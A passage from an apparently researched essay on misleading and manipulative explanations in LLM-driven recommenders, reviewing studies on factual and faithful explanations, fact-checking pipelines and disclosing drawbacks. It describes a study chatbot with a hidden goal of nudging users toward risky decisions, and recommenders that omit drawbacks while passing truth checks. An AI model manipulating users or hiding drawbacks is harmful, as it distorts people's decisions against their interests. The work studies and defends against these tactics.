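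The evaluation doesn't settle whether a pleasant tone can manipulate users. Its eight cues include neither flattery nor omission, so it can't show the effect of a friendly greeting. Because all three groups got one-sided information, it also can't show how people would have chosen after reading both sides.

### Checking that explanations are true

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) defines an explanation as misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. An inaccurate explanation does little damage if nobody acts on it, and an accurate one can persuade people without misleading them. The paper cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which inaccurate explanations from a language model could be more persuasive than honest ones, so inaccuracy and persuasiveness may well occur together.

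An explanation can be accurate in two ways. It is factual if its statements are true, and faithful if it fairly represents how the system made its choice. For example, a recommender might suggest *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris". That explanation isn't factual, because *Casino Royale* isn't set in Paris. Another system might give the film's spy hero as its reason when it used only the ratings of people with similar tastes. The film does have a spy hero, but the explanation isn't faithful.

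The "quiet street" claim in version D isn't factual. "We chose this hotel for its breakfast" isn't faithful if the site chose it for the commission, even if the breakfast is good. Version C, which praises the breakfast and omits the noise, is harder to classify. Maes and colleagues also object to framing that misleads the user, which seems to include version C. Yet one of the tools they suggest, a program that scores the proportion of true statements in a text, would give version C the top score.

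Qin and colleagues built a film recommender that fact-checks its explanations by prompting a language model, without retraining it. The model chooses one of six persuasive strategies, such as appealing to emotion or citing awards, and drafts an explanation from facts in a database. A separate prompt compares each claim in the draft with the database. This prompt doesn't include the conversation, so the user's wishes can't affect the check. If the check finds an error, another prompt corrects the draft, and the cycle can run twice.

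On two standard sets of conversations, this raised the explanations' credibility to 4.15 and 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best competing systems. Persuasiveness rose as well, by about 5 per cent on average, so honesty didn't seem to cost the system any acceptances. But ChatGPT played the users and GPT-4 scored the results, and the formula for persuasiveness has a flaw. It simplifies to

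persuasiveness = (intention after the explanation − intention from the title)/(intention with full information − intention from the title)

Suppose a viewer who sees only a film's title rates their intention to watch it at 2 out of 5, and would rate it at 3 with full information. An explanation that raises this intention to 3 scores 1, while one that oversells the film and raises it to 5 scores 3, so a higher score can mean a more misleading text.

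The method also needs several language model calls for every explanation, which takes time and money. It checks only what the draft contains. One of the six strategies is to emphasise an item's positive aspects, so the system could well write version C and then confirm that every statement in it is true.

### Using the system's real reasons

A recommender can also base its text on the factors that led it to choose the item. Leng, Liu and Ruiz do this for restaurants in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*. Their system calculates which features of a new restaurant, and which restaurants the customer has already rated highly, contributed most to its prediction. A language model receives only these and must list the evidence it will use before it writes two or three sentences. A simple program can check the list, which the system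 removes before the customer sees the text.

In the most thorough version, the language model also writes several drafts and scores each from the point of view of a fan of each earlier restaurant. Any draft that mentions a restaurant or feature not supplied to the model should get very low marks. If the system uses K earlier restaurants, P plans and E drafts, the number of calls to the model is

1 + KP + E + KE

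With three of each, one recommendation takes 22 calls. A fixed template that states the same evidence needs none, though it will read less smoothly.

This approach should prevent the kind of invention Wardatzky and colleagues' raters missed. It won't necessarily bring out drawbacks, because the ban on unlisted features also covers bad ones. If a restaurant's noise played little part in the prediction, the model isn't allowed to mention it. In addition, one of the scores used to choose between drafts measures persuasiveness. Leng and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,363 people, but they asked for opinions, such as whether an explanation would help a friend decide, so the results can't show whether anyone enjoyed the meal.

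### Stating the drawbacks

The obvious remedy for version C is to require at least one serious drawback alongside the benefits, preferably on its own line, since criticism in flowing prose had little effect in the film experiment by Balog and colleagues. The company would have to take the drawback from a record of common complaints. Just asking a model to be balanced probably won't be enough, since none of the 18 methods Alessa and colleagues tried on review summaries worked for every model.

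The main cost of disclosing the noise is lost sales. A site that mentions it will lose light sleepers, as it should, but also some heavy sleepers who would have enjoyed the hotel. Sites that don't mention noise at their own hotels may get those bookings.

Drawbacks can also make the rest of a text more believable. In the camera experiment, some participants distrusted the bar charts because many showed almost only good ratings. One wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good, there has to be some opposers". They took the charts more seriously when a few of the ratings were middling. This gives honest companies a reason to mention drawbacks, but a dishonest site could mention a minor one, such as "The breakfast room closes at ten", to seem candid while leaving out the street.

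### Flagging manipulation as it happens

Software can also point out manipulative tactics during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such a tool with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as nudging people towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a tag under each manipulative reply and could click to see the suspect phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the interest it might serve.

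Without the tool, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. This reduction is far larger than the weak effect of sponsorship labels on choices of e-books, perhaps because the tool's tags identify what is wrong with a particular sentence. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and Smith and colleagues had no group that saw only the opening notice, so its warning that the chatbot could be manipulative may have caused much of the reduction by itself.

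The tool lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The drop was warranted for this chatbot, but the experiment didn't include an honest one, so it didn't measure how much useful advice people would reject because of a mistaken tag.

Mistaken tags would be common with present methods. In the experiment, the chatbot reported which tactic it was using, but a shop's chatbot would not do this. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately. A language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

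Even a reliable tool of this kind would work poorly on the hotel descriptions. It might tag the greeting in version B as flattery, although that text hides nothing. It would have no phrase to highlight in version C, because the problem there is a missing sentence.

### Letting users choose the tone

A booking site could let users switch to plain descriptions. Readers differ widely in which tones they enjoy, so this option would at least spare some of them irritation. The evidence that the option would protect anyone is indirect, and the people most easily swayed by warm text may be the least likely to turn it off.

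The setting could also change the facts by accident, as a request for a positive tone did when it removed the syringes from the Pinterest caption. A safer design would settle the list of facts first, including the noise, and let the setting change only the wording. The site would then have to check each version against the list.

Neutral text can help users decide better, even though people often prefer richer prose. In the camera experiment, the dry list of price, brand and type got the lowest rating of the three explanations but led to the most accurate judgments. This result is evidence against the objection, which some designers may raise, that neutral text helps users less.

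Plain text fails when it gives too little information. In one of Tintarev and Masthoff's film experiments, participants who were told only whether a film was among the 250 most highly rated on a popular website felt unable to say how much they would like it in 56 per cent of cases. The figure was 4 per cent for participants who read an equally plain text giving the genre and one other fact. The 56 per cent figure is unreliable because only a handful of people were left in that group, but they lacked information about the film, which a warmer tone would not have supplied.
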